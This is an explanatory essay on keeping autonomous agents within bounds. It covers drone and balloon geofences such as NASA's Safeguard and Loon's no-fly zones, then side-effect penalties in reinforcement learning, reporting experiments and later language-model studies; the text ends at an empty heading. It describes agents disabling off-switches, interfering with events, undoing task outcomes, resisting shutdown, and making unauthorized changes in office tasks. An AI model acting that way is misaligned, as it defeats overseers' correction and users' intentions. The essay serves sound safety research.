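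However, Loon could reuse the system for other dangers. To avoid storms, the engineers marked the air above dangerous weather as temporary no-fly zones with a minimum safe altitude. That altitude was 5,000 feet above the highest cloud within 100 km, or at least 60,000 feet if a satellite-based storm index passed a threshold. Both the hand-written and the learned controllers could then avoid storms using the logic that already kept balloons out of certain countries. The same approach would work for any harm whose location somebody can map and keep current.

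### A fence with its own sensors and its own switch

Loon's no-fly system was part of the software that steered the balloons, whereas NASA built Safeguard as a separate device for small and medium-sized drones. *SAFEGUARD* (Young, Dill and colleagues, 2017) starts from the idea that a very simple system, which engineers can verify thoroughly, can limit a complicated one that they can't. The drone's autopilot may be cheap or poorly tested, but Safeguard only has to detect when the drone is about to go where it shouldn't and stop it.

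Before the flight, the operator loads one *stay-in region*, which the drone must not leave, and any number of *stay-out regions* within it. Each region is a polygon with a minimum and maximum altitude, as Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues (2018) specify in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*.

A stay-in region is safer when nobody is sure what harm lies outside it. An operator loses some flights by leaving a friendly country out of a stay-in region, but risks a protest by leaving a hostile one off a list of stay-out regions. The Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, also makes exclusion the default, since it requires a pilotless aircraft to have special authorization from each state it flies over. A fleet like Loon's could still use a stay-in region made up of the high seas and the countries with a current agreement.

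Safeguard surrounds every region with three boundaries. The *hard boundary* is the limit itself. The *terminate boundary* lies a distance ε before it, where ε is the farthest the drone could travel after its motors lose power. The *warning boundary* comes earlier still, at a distance that depends on ε times a factor ρ, which the operator sets above 1. At the warning boundary, Safeguard signals the autopilot or the pilot, who can still turn the drone around. At the terminate boundary, it treats the drone as out of control and triggers a separate mechanism, which might cut the power or open a parachute.

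For example, a drone takes about 2.5 seconds to fall from a height of 30 m, since √(2 × 30 / 9.8) ≈ 2.5. If it was flying at 8 m/s, it would travel about 20 m in that time, ignoring wind and air resistance. Its terminate boundary must lie 20 m before the hard boundary, and if ρ is 2, the warning comes at about 40 m. At 2 m/s, the distances shrink to 5 m and 10 m. Safeguard recalculates them throughout the flight, so a slow drone can work close to the hard boundary.

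Young and colleagues tested Safeguard on an eight-rotor drone at NASA's Langley Research Center. In one set of flights, they left Safeguard unconnected to the drone's controls, flew the drone across a boundary repeatedly, and recorded Safeguard's signals. It gave no false alarms and missed no crossings. In another set, they planned a route that followed a street for about 200 m and led into a stay-out zone over a junction. When the warning came, the drone stopped and backed away. It approached twice more at lower speeds and backed away each time. Finally, the researchers simulated a broken autopilot that ignored the warning. When the drone reached the terminate boundary, Safeguard forced it to land, and it did not enter the zone.

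Forcing the drone to land instead of cutting its power spared the drone, but it made this flight weaker evidence about how far a falling drone would travel. Young and colleagues list a better estimate of that distance as further work.

The geometry is more reliable. Safeguard uses two methods to decide whether a drone is inside a polygon. One draws a ray from the drone and counts how many edges of the polygon it crosses; an odd number means the drone is inside. The other calculates how many times the polygon winds around the drone. Dill and colleagues gave formal proofs for many of the component functions and compared the finished code with its specification at 200 points for each of 500 polygons. A geofence is more likely to fail because of a bad position, a bad map, or a vehicle that doesn't respond as planned than because of a geometry error.

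### Wrong positions and shared hardware

Most geofences rely on satellite navigation. Buildings can block or weaken the signals, or reflect them so that they arrive late and shift the calculated position. People can also jam the signals or broadcast counterfeit ones that produce a false position. A drone can easily detect that it has lost its position, and can then land or turn back. A false position is worse because it looks normal, just as a wrong reward is harder for an agent to deal with than a missing one.

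The remedy is a second source of position that fails for different reasons. An extra satellite receiver would not be enough, since the same building or jammer could affect both. For its tests, NASA chose a network of small ground transmitters that works independently of satellites. The operator also needs a rule for when the two sources disagree, and a cautious one is to assume the drone is at whichever position is closer to the boundary.

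In most commercial drones, the fence also shares the autopilot's sensors, processor and operating system. If the autopilot fails, the fence fails with it, when the operator needs it most. A fence has to handle events like the one on 2 August 2010, when a US Navy unmanned helicopter, the MQ-8 Fire Scout, stopped responding to commands during a test and entered the protected airspace around Washington.

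Safeguard avoids this by having its own processor, its own sensors and its own connection to whatever ends the flight. This adds weight and cost, although Young and colleagues thought a rugged version could weigh about 8 ounces (under 250 grams). Dill and colleagues accept that a drone with very good sensors could run Safeguard's functions on its existing hardware, but note that this gives up some assurance. Someone judging a geofence should therefore check whether it keeps working if the autopilot freezes. If it doesn't, it protects only against a working autopilot that has chosen a bad route.

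### Outdated maps

Even if a map's coordinates are exact, its legal boundaries can be out of date, because a government may close airspace at short notice or an agreement may expire while the vehicle is in the air. This matters most on long flights. Loon's balloons typically stayed up for hundreds of days, and its longest flight lasted 312, so checking the boundaries only at launch could not have been enough.

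European researchers in the GEOSAFE project tested commercial geofences on 280 flights in France, Germany and Latvia over a year. According to SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Avoiding no-fly zones in busy low-level airspace*, most drones could handle restrictions that operators loaded before take-off. The technology for restrictions that change during a flight was not yet mature enough for the most advanced services, though the researchers expected it to develop quickly. No single product matched the rules of all the countries.

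Dill and colleagues borrowed standards from commercial aviation for checking map data. The standards cover seven qualities, including accuracy, completeness, protection against corruption, a record of every change, and whether the data applies to the period of the flight. These checks will catch a mistyped coordinate or a damaged file, but if a ministry withdrew its consent this morning, the map will be wrong until someone learns of it and makes the change.

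Operators can limit the damage by giving every permission in the table an expiry date and treating the area as forbidden once that date passes. They should also name a person responsible for renewing each entry, and decide in advance what a vehicle should do if it loses contact and can't receive updates. With these rules, if someone forgets to update the map, the vehicle stays out of areas that may still be safe rather than entering ones that no longer are.

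### Warnings without enforcement

Some fences warn the pilot but don't stop the drone. DJI, the Chinese company that is the world's largest maker of consumer drones, used to block its drones from flying in certain restricted zones unless the pilot first had the zone unlocked. In January 2025 it announced that in the United States it would replace these zones with the aviation regulator's map data and alert pilots who flew near a restricted area. It reasoned that the operator bears final responsibility for a flight.

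Warning pilots instead of blocking them has some merit, because a fence that physically blocks a drone also blocks people who have permission, such as a fire crew that needs to fly near an airport, and a company's private map may not match the official one. But a warning only works on somebody who receives it, understands it and wants to comply. A careless pilot can dismiss it. An automated agent may have no rule for responding to it, or may fail to respond, as the simulated broken autopilot did in NASA's tests.

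An operator who relies on warnings should therefore connect the boundary to a mechanism that acts automatically, as Safeguard does with its terminate signal. A person can grant legitimate exceptions by issuing permission for a particular flight, place and time.

### Vehicles that can't hold a course

Safeguard's design assumes that a drone will travel only a short distance after its motors stop, but a balloon keeps drifting with the wind. If every wind within reach blows towards a border at 10 m/s, the balloon will drift 432 km in 12 hours whatever its controller chooses. The warning therefore has to come hundreds of kilometres before the border, when the forecast is still uncertain. Ending the flight is also less useful, because the balloon keeps drifting as it descends and may come down in the country it was supposed to avoid.

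The main remedy is to act earlier. In December and January, winds at Loon's launch site in Winnemucca, Nevada, could carry balloons into regions it wanted to avoid, so it could launch on fewer days. Young and colleagues consider similar measures for drones, such as refusing take-off when the wind is above a limit, or enlarging the buffers to allow for the strongest forecast wind. Operators can also seek permission from the countries downwind, even if they don't plan to fly there. More steering power would help too, and Loon flew prototype controllers for balloons that could push themselves sideways.

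Better average performance doesn't necessarily mean fewer incursions. Pasetsky and colleagues' planner beat Perciatelli44 in normal simulated winds, but it treats its wind estimates as correct. Its advantage shrank as the researchers increased the forecast errors, and disappeared at about three times the usual level. Balloons are probably most likely to cross a border by accident when the forecast is badly wrong, so operators should compare controllers in those conditions as well as typical ones.

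### What straying cost over Romania

The consequences of crossing a border can be serious and can change quickly, as events in Romania in 2026 show. The drones there were weapons from the war in neighbouring Ukraine, so the stakes were much higher than for a research balloon.

At least 19 drones had entered Romanian airspace in 2026 by late July, according to ABC News' *Romania shoots down stray drones from Ukraine war after years of incursions* (2026). The defence ministry had recorded 50 cases of drones or fragments on Romanian territory since 2022. In May, a drone crashed into an apartment block in the town of Galati and injured a mother and child. About a week later, a sea drone exploded in the Black Sea port of Constanta without causing casualties, according to Digital Journal's *Sea drone explodes in the Romanian port of Constanta, no casualties* (2026).

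For years Romania had mostly responded by sending up fighter jets, collecting debris and complaining to Moscow. It passed a law in 2025 that allowed its forces to shoot drones down, but didn't use the law over its own territory until July 2026, when its pilots destroyed three in three days. The foreign ministry then summoned the Russian ambassador, presented him with pieces of a drone and expelled a Russian diplomat. Russia's embassy denied that Russia had ever directed combat drones at Romania and promised to respond to the expulsion.

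The border did not move, but the consequences of crossing it became more serious. Radu Tudor, a Romanian military analyst, thought the Galati crash might have changed the authorities' attitude. If so, even an operator with no connection to the war would have had reason to raise its estimate of how serious the consequences of a stray drone over Romania could be. Operators therefore need to review the severity they assign to each zone after incidents involving other people's vehicles as well as their own.

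Crossing a border unintentionally is a weak defence. Under the general international law of state responsibility, a state can breach an obligation without intending to, unless the particular rule requires intent. It is harder to say whether unintended harm can also count as an illegal use of force, which is a much graver matter than unauthorized entry. *Drones Over Europe* (van Benthem and Schmitt, 2026) examines that question. Romania held Russia responsible before the question was settled. An operator whose vehicle strays because of wind or jamming should expect the other government to react before it asks about the cause.

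### Lines that other governments don't accept

A geofence also depends on everyone agreeing where the line is and what it means. In late August 2022, an Iranian ship began towing a US Navy sea drone, a Saildrone Explorer, in the Persian Gulf and released it after a US patrol ship and a helicopter arrived. A few days later, an Iranian warship seized two more in the Red Sea and gave them back the next day. The US Navy said the drones had been in international waters, while Iran said they were a danger to shipping.

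If governments dispute the position of a border, the operator can draw the fence around the largest area that any of them claims and add a margin for navigation errors. This gives up some useful space, and some operators will refuse because staying out might look like accepting the claim. Whether to stay out is a decision for a government or a company's lawyers, and the agent should receive only the resulting line.

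A more cautious boundary might not have prevented the seizures, though, because Iran said it objected to unmanned vessels in a shipping lane, not to where its own waters began. To avoid that objection, the Navy would have had to geofence off busy shipping lanes too, and someone would have had to foresee that Iran would object.

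## Penalizing side effects

A geofence protects only against objections that somebody foresaw. Researchers designed the *impact penalty* to work without that foresight. It reduces the agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world, by some measure, so nobody has to list everything the agent might damage or everyone it might offend. The agent should then make only the changes that earn at least as much reward from its task as the penalty subtracts.

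Penalizing side effects rests on the assumption that people have already arranged most environments to suit themselves (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*). If so, a large change nobody asked for is more likely to do harm than good.

Penalizing side effects is more flexible than banning irreversible actions. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares an agent whose shortest path across a room would break a vase with one that has to break eggs to make an omelette. A ban would save the vase but rule out the omelette. With a penalty of the right size, the first agent goes around the vase, because breaking it saves only a little time, and the second still breaks the eggs, because the omelette earns a large reward.

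With a side-effect penalty, the agent's total reward at each step can be written as the task reward minus β × *d*, where *d* is the distance between the current state of the world and a comparison state. The designer has to choose the comparison state, called the *comparison baseline*, and the measure of distance, called the *deviation measure*. The number β, which some papers call λ, sets the weight of the penalty relative to the task reward.

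### What to compare the world with

Suppose a robot starts work in a kitchen at 9:00 and moves a chair at 9:05. At 9:07 a person drinks the coffee on the table. At 9:10 the robot mops the floor. The penalty for mopping depends on which of three baselines the designer chose.

| Baseline | The world it describes | What counts as a change at 9:10 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The kitchen as it was at 9:00 | The chair, the coffee and the floor |
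| Inaction from the start | The kitchen at 9:10 if the robot had never done anything | The chair and the floor |
| Inaction from the present step | The kitchen at 9:10 if the robot had skipped only its latest action | The floor |

The starting state is the easiest baseline to record, but using it penalizes the robot for changes it didn't cause, including the movement of a clock's hands. The other baselines avoid this, but they require a way to predict what would have happened without the robot.

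*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the baseline of inaction from the present step, usually called *stepwise inaction*. The robot is penalized for each action once, when it takes it. This can miss delayed effects. If the robot puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it falls off and breaks, the baseline also includes a broken vase, so the robot is never penalized for it. The usual fix is an *inaction rollout*, in which the robot simulates two futures and compares them over several steps. In one it acts and then stays idle, and in the other it stays idle throughout.

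### How to measure the difference

Counting how many things changed is a poor measure of side effects because it treats pushing a box one square along a wall the same as pushing it into a corner, where the agent can't get it out. The main alternatives measure what the agent can still do afterwards.

*Reachability* measures how easily the agent can get from one state to another. If the best route takes *N* steps, the reachability is γ to the power *N*, where γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.97, and a state the agent cannot reach has a reachability of 0. If γ is 1, distance no longer matters, and only permanent losses count.

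The simplest measure based on reachability is *unreachability*, which is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state. Its serious flaw is that any irreversible action makes the baseline unreachable, so the agent receives the full penalty of 1 whether it has broken one vase or a hundred.

Krakovna and colleagues introduced *relative reachability*, which measures lost reachability across every state instead of just one. For each state, it takes the reachability from the baseline minus the reachability from the agent's current state, and counts a gain as zero. The penalty is the average of these losses. Suppose a room has ten possible states, all reachable from the baseline, and γ is 1. Pushing a box to the right makes one state unreachable, the original arrangement with the robot on its original side of the box. Pushing the box into a corner makes six unreachable. The relative reachability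 penalties are 0.1 and 0.6, while the unreachability penalty is 1 in both cases.

*Attainable utility preservation* replaces the states with *auxiliary goals*, which the agent doesn't pursue and which serve only to measure how its actions change what could still be achieved. For each auxiliary goal *i*, the quantity *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent could expect on that goal if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued the goal as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes:

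*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × [ Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)| ] ÷ [ Σ *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅) ]

The first sum adds up how far the action shifts the agent's prospects on each auxiliary goal. Dividing by the second sum makes the penalty a fraction of the agent's total prospects, so it doesn't depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

For example, suppose a robot's two auxiliary goals are to get a box to the window and to get itself to the door. If it does nothing, it could earn 8 on the first and 12 on the second, a total of 20. If the robot pushes the box into a corner, it can never get the box to the window, so the first value falls to 0 and the second stays at 12. The scaled penalty is 8 ÷ 20, or 0.4. If the robot goes around the box instead, the time this takes lowers each value by 0.5, and the penalty is 1 ÷ 20, or 0.05.

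Suppose pushing the box into the corner earns 10 on the task and going around earns 9. Treating each route as one action, the totals are 10 − 0.4λ and 9 − 0.05λ. The robot goes around once 0.35λ is greater than 1, or λ is greater than about 2.9. If λ exceeds 180, the total for going around is negative and the robot stays where it is. Any value in between gives the right behavior.

That range is wide only because the measure clearly separates the two routes. If going around had a penalty of 0.37, the robot would use the corner until λ reached 25 and then do nothing, so no value of λ would make it go around. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range can be so small that lowering λ in fixed steps might skip it and turn an idle agent into an unsafe one.

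The auxiliary goals don't have to include the goal that people care about. Turner and colleagues chose theirs at random and argued that serious damage interferes with many goals. Spilling paint, for instance, interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, groups relative reachability and attainable utility together because both add up differences in value between the baseline and the present. The two measures differ in how they define value and in whether they count gains as well as losses.

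Penalizing gains in what an agent can achieve, as well as losses, discourages it from disabling its off-switch. An agent that is about to be switched off can achieve almost nothing if it stays idle, so disabling the switch improves its prospects on nearly every goal. A measure that counts only losses would not penalize this. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains also makes it harder for the agent to bring about changes that people would welcome.

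### Three bad incentives

A badly designed penalty can lead an agent to cause harm it would not have caused without the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues identified three ways this happens and tested each in a small grid world. They trained a simple learning agent for 10,000 episodes with each combination of baseline and measure and averaged the results over 20 runs. They scaled the scores from 0, for the behavior they feared, to 1, for the behavior they wanted.

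*Interference* means stopping events that the agent did not cause. In the test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, and the agent can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the starting state as the baseline, agents using either relative reachability or attainable utility scored 0. Eating sushi is irreversible, so they avoided the penalty by knocking the dish off the belt. Both inaction baselines brought the score close to 1. In an office, an agent penalized for changes from the starting state would have a reason to stop people from deleting their own old files.

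Simply exempting other people's actions from the penalty can create a different problem. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an early essay on attainable utility, points out that an agent that isn't penalized for other agents' effects has an incentive to get them to cause side effects it would be penalized for causing itself.

*Offsetting* means undoing the benefits of the task. In this example, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns its reward by lifting the vase off. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the vase is broken in the comparison world, so the agent's vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. Under this baseline, the agent lifted the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. Stepwise inaction removed this incentive. Relative reachability with γ at 1 also removed it, even with inaction from the start,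 because lifting the vase is reversible and incurs no penalty under that measure.

*Magnitude insensitivity* means ignoring the size of the damage once some damage is unavoidable. In the test for it, an agent has to move a box to reach its goal and can push it to the right or, more quickly, down into a corner. Either way, it can't restore the exact starting state. The unreachability penalty scored 0 with every baseline, the same as no penalty, while relative reachability and attainable utility came close to 1.

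| Bad incentive | Design that produces it | Designs that avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Interference | Starting-state baseline, with relative reachability or attainable utility | Either inaction baseline |
| Offsetting | Inaction from the start, with most measures | Stepwise inaction; relative reachability that counts only permanent losses |
| Magnitude insensitivity | Unreachability | Relative reachability; attainable utility |

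Relative reachability and attainable utility with stepwise inaction did well on all three tests. But for each design, the researchers tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of good behavior, which a real designer would not have. Success therefore shows only that a suitable β exists, though failure even with the best of the eight values is strong evidence against a design.

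### Testing attainable utility one design choice at a time

Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison with five grid worlds. The agent earned 1 point for completing its task and lost 2 from its final score if it caused the side effect being tested, but it did not observe this penalty. The five side effects were wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. The agents used randomly drawn auxiliary goals, 30 by default, and λ was 0.67.

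| Version | Tests it failed |
|---|---|
| Attainable utility with stepwise inaction and rollouts | None |
| Same, but starting-state baseline | Off-switch, pallet |
| Same, but inaction from the start | Vase |
| Same, but counting only losses | Off-switch |
| Learned without a world model, so no rollouts | Off-switch |
| Relative reachability, inaction from the start | Off-switch, vase |
| No penalty | Crate, person, off-switch |

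The version without rollouts failed because waiting one step barely changes what the agent can achieve afterward. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays switched on, and the discount factor γ is 0.996. The agent can expect a total of 250 if it disables the switch now, or 249 if it waits one step first. The penalty is the difference, 1, even though the agent would be switched off if it stayed idle. Using a rollout in which the agent stays idle until the shutdown makes the difference large enough to matter.

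These results don't show that attainable utility is a better measure than relative reachability. Turner and colleagues tested relative reachability with a baseline of inaction from the start and counted only losses. Attainable utility failed the same two tests as relative reachability when they gave it those features one at a time. They expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with their own baseline and with gains counted.

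Five random auxiliary goals were enough to produce good behavior. Agents with λ above 1 never reached the goal. Reaching it ended the episode, which reduced the agent's prospects on every auxiliary goal to zero and made the scaled penalty exactly 1. The net reward for finishing was therefore 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

### Rewarding the agent for what it could do next

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, started from a reason why side effects matter: people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. An agent that has broken a vase can't put flowers in it. Their method adds a reward for keeping later tasks possible:

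1. Draw a possible later task at random. Each task is to reach one particular state, and all states are equally likely.
2. Work out how many steps, *N*, the agent would need to get there from its present state. The credit for that task is γ to the power *N*, or 0 if the agent can't get there.
3. Average the credits over many tasks and multiply by β. The agent receives the whole amount when its current task ends, and a fraction 1 − γ of it at each step before that.

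By itself, this method causes interference. A later task that involves the sushi is possible only if nobody eats it, so the agent takes the dish away to keep it from being eaten. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary *reference agent* that has followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, since the start of the episode. Both agents then start the later task, and the credit counts only when both have completed it. If the reference agent needs *N*′ steps, the credit becomes γ raised to the larger of *N* and *N*′.

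With γ at 0.99, an agent that needs 3 steps to finish a task earns 0.951 if its reference agent needs 5. It would earn the same if it also needed 5, so it has no reason to make the task easier than it would have been by default. If the person has eaten the sushi in the reference agent's world, the reference agent can't complete a task that needs the sushi, so the real agent gets no credit for that task and gains nothing by rescuing the sushi. If the agent breaks a vase that would otherwise have survived, it loses the credit for every task that needs the vase.

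The paper also formally defines interference. An agent has an incentive to interfere if, without the reward for the current task, any policy earns more than the default policy. The new method creates no such incentive in worlds without randomness. The larger of *N* and *N*′ is always at least *N*′, so the credit is at most γ to the power *N*′, which is what an agent following the default policy earns. In such worlds the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability with inaction from the start.

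Randomness makes the comparison harder. Suppose a visitor knocks over a vase on one visit in ten. The agent should leave the visitor alone on that visit and avoid knocking over the vase on the other nine, so it has to know what the visitor would have done each time. A simulator can replay the same random events for the reference agent, but Krakovna and colleagues did not know how to do this in the real world.

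The older baseline, inaction from the start, was chosen over stepwise inaction because of an example with a door. An agent going to the shop has to open the front door, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With stepwise inaction and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close the door. With inaction from the start, the vase is intact in the comparison world, so the agent still has a reason to close the door.

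But using inaction from the start as the baseline brings back the incentive to return a rescued vase to the conveyor belt. Krakovna and colleagues propose fixing this in the task reward, by rewarding the agent for every moment the vase is intact and not just for lifting it. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no clear end state to reward, and that a reward high enough to prevent offsetting might also outweigh the penalty for side effects of reaching that state. They add that an agent that keeps receiving reward has a reason to resist being switched off, and conclude that offsetting is unsolved. A good baseline would have to distinguish closing the door, which undoes only a step towards the task, from returning the vase, which undoes the task's purpose.

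In the experiments, an exact version of the method with the reference agent caused no interference and no side effects in any world it could handle. These included the sushi and box tests and a puzzle in which the agent collects two coins with two boxes in the way. A simpler method, which rewards the agent for being able to return to the starting state, did no better on the box and coin tests than giving no extra reward, because collecting a coin is irreversible. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory. A neural-network approximation could still run, but it averaged 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no extra reward. On the sushi test, adding the reference agent cut the approximation's interference from 0.64 to 0.05 incidents per episode.

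Krakovna and colleagues set β here to the highest value that still let the agent complete its task. Other designers could use the same rule, which requires no list of harms. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* later gave the general approach a theoretical basis. It considers an agent that will learn its true objective only later, and shows that the agent's best plan until then is to balance its provisional reward against its ability to achieve a range of future tasks.

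### When doing nothing is a bad default

All of these methods except the starting-state baseline need a description of inaction, and inaction is sometimes dangerous. If a self-driving car on a winding road does nothing, it crashes. Krakovna and colleagues observe that spilling coffee in the car doesn't count as a side effect when compared with a crash.

A balloon has the same problem, because doing nothing means drifting. If the wind blows towards a closed border, drifting across incurs no penalty under either inaction baseline, while turning away counts as a deviation. The operators would have to specify a better default, such as heading for the nearest permitted airspace. Lindner and colleagues say experts can sometimes write a safe default policy, but warn that this takes time and isn't always feasible.

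A different failure occurs in environments where small disturbances grow, as they do in weather. Any action there leads to a world very different from the one without it, so the penalty is large for every action and the agent does nothing. If the designer lowers λ until the agent moves, the penalty may no longer deter real damage. Better prediction makes this worse, because an agent that predicts more consequences incurs a larger penalty. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, rather than comparing two particular histories, but in 2021 they knew of no working version.

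A penalty can also measure the wrong quantity. In one example, an agent runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. Changing the penalty weight λ doesn't help, since it only changes how much the plant runs.

### From grid worlds to SafeLife

Researchers can calculate every value exactly in a grid world with a few dozen states, but results there are little evidence of how a method will perform in larger environments. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test and noted that relative reachability and attainable utility needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds.

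SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. An agent moves through the grid, creating and destroying cells to earn rewards. The grid also contains green patterns that are unrelated to its task and easy to damage. Cells next to the agent cannot come to life or die, so the agent can disrupt a moving pattern just by walking up to it. The levels have billions of possible states.

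Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, adapted attainable utility preservation to SafeLife. It was impractical to learn the values of many random goals at this scale, so they used one:

1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps and recorded what it observed.
2. A neural network learned to compress each observation into a single number. That number became the auxiliary reward, although it had no obvious meaning.
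3. A second network spent a million steps learning how much of this reward the agent could obtain from each situation.
4. The agent then trained on its real task for 3.9 million steps, with a penalty for changing the attainable amount. The researchers raised λ gradually from 0.001 to 0.1 so that the agent could learn the task before caution became expensive.

They compared it with several other agents, including one they trained with a standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), and no penalty. For each of four tasks, they generated sets of eight levels (usually four sets) and ran most sets five times. The side-effect score measured how far the final arrangement of green cells was from the one that would have developed without the agent.

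| Task | Side effects as a share of PPO's | Task reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns in marked areas | 27.8% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

This was good evidence that the method could work beyond toy problems, but the benefit varied a lot between tasks. A much cruder penalty on every cell that differed from the start of the level caused fewer side effects than attainable utility when the task was to remove red cells or to build among extra green ones, but the agent also earned less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, the agent with the crude penalty usually earned nothing and wandered about, as expected with a starting-state baseline in a world that changes by itself.

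Turner and colleagues could not fully explain their success. They suspected that damage lowers the attainable value of most goals at once, so one arbitrary goal can stand in for many. But four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, the opposite of what the grid worlds had suggested. The penalized agent also earned more reward than the unpenalized one on two tasks, so they wondered whether the penalty worked partly by helping the agent learn.

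The results were also sensitive to λ. On the easiest building task, a final value of 0.5 made the agent more cautious than the usual 0.1, and at higher values it stopped moving. The main comparison tested agents on the same levels they had trained on. In a separate experiment, side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, although even the worst settings for attainable utility beat PPO. The penalty affected only what the agent eventually learned, so the agent could still do serious damage during training.

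### What later work has tested

In the several years since these experiments, research has moved towards accounting for other agents and using other definitions of a side effect. Some of it looks at harm to someone else's prospects instead of the agent's own. *Be Considerate* (2021) describes Empathetic Q-learning, in which the agent also learns how much value another agent will get and weighs that alongside its own when it acts. This can prevent some harm that doesn't reduce the acting agent's own options.

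*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) is the most direct recent test of attainable utility. In its grid world, an agent crosses land inhabited by eight species, which are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. A fixed λ of 0.2 suited neither season. Over 70 steps, the agent with this λ harmed 88 animals in summer, while an agent whose λ adjusted to recent results harmed 61. In winter the fixed-λ agent harmed fewer animals, 19 against 55, but it once stood still for 33 steps in a row and visited only 19 squares, while the other agent visited 36.

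Overman and Bayati also adapted the penalty for language models, which cannot practically calculate their prospects on auxiliary goals. Five small models scored each possible action on matters such as honesty and physical harm, and the penalty was the total difference between those scores and the scores of a cautious alternative. They tested it on two text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of games about moral choices, again with an adjustable λ. When they aimed for a violation rate of 10%, the rate in one game fell from 21.5% to 10.9% and the average reward fell from 54 to 49. In the other, the violation rate fell from 30% to 8.2% and the agent kept 76% of its reward.

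This version keeps the formula but gives up part of the original aim, because someone again had to name the kinds of harm, if only in broad terms. The random auxiliary goals contained no information about which effects were bad, whereas each of the five scorers was instructed to look for a particular kind of wrongdoing.

*RLVP* (2026) goes further and penalizes agents in training for specific acts that a program can verify. It also confirms the old lesson that penalties must be balanced with a reward for finishing the task. When the researchers trained an agent on penalties alone, its success rate fell to zero in every run.

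Other researchers now measure side effects by whether the user permitted them rather than by their size. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading language models on 201 simulated office tasks and checked for changes outside the user's *authorization*, meaning what the user had explicitly or implicitly permitted. The agents made such changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs where they achieved the requested goal. The rate was highest for ambiguous requests, but it still averaged 8.4% on tasks where the request was clear and the hazard lay in how the files and tools were connected.

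## What a penalty misses when the agent has no variable for the harm

An impact penalty uses the agent's own model to predict the world after the agent acts and the world at a baseline, then compares the two. *Low impact agency* points out that this model will always be imperfect. If it has no variable for some harm, neither prediction includes that harm, and the penalty is the same whether or not the action causes it. The penalty can then deter the action only if the harm comes with other changes that the model does represent. For example, a robot with no variable for a sleeping baby may still let it sleep if the only way to wake it is to knock over an object the robot does represent.

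### A balloon that no penalty weight can correct

Suppose a balloon's controller can catch a good wind across a closed border, take a longer legal route, or do nothing. The table gives invented figures for each option's task reward and unweighted penalty, and the total for three values of the weight λ. The legal route has the higher penalty because it takes more changes of height, which use more battery and leave the balloon able to do slightly less afterwards.

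| Option | Task reward | Penalty | Total, λ = 10 | Total, λ = 30 | Total, λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the border | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Take the legal route | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The legal route earns less than crossing and has a higher penalty, so no λ of zero or more will make the balloon choose it. Crossing beats doing nothing until λ reaches 40, where 0.9 − 0.01λ falls to 0.5. Above 40, the balloon does nothing, but the wind may still carry it into the closed country.

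An operator could follow the usual advice and lower λ from a high value until the agent becomes useful. The balloon would sit idle at λ = 50 and start doing its job at λ = 39. It would cross the border to do that job, and nothing in the flight log would look wrong.

Suppose the controller does represent the border, and this raises the penalty for crossing to 0.06. The legal route then has the highest total for any λ between 2.5 and 15. With any crossing penalty above about 0.027, there is some λ for which the legal route has the highest total. Loon's route maps had a penalty of this kind because its engineers had entered the no-fly zones in a table.

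Changing λ doesn't help in Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant either, but that agent measures its waste, so a designer could fix the penalty by giving poisons more weight. The balloon's designers would have to add a variable for the border before they could fix its penalty.

An operator can check for this problem before the first flight by calculating the penalty for a harmful action and for the harmless alternative. If the harmful action earns more reward and its penalty is no higher, changing λ won't make the agent prefer the harmless one.

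### Acts too small to disturb many goals

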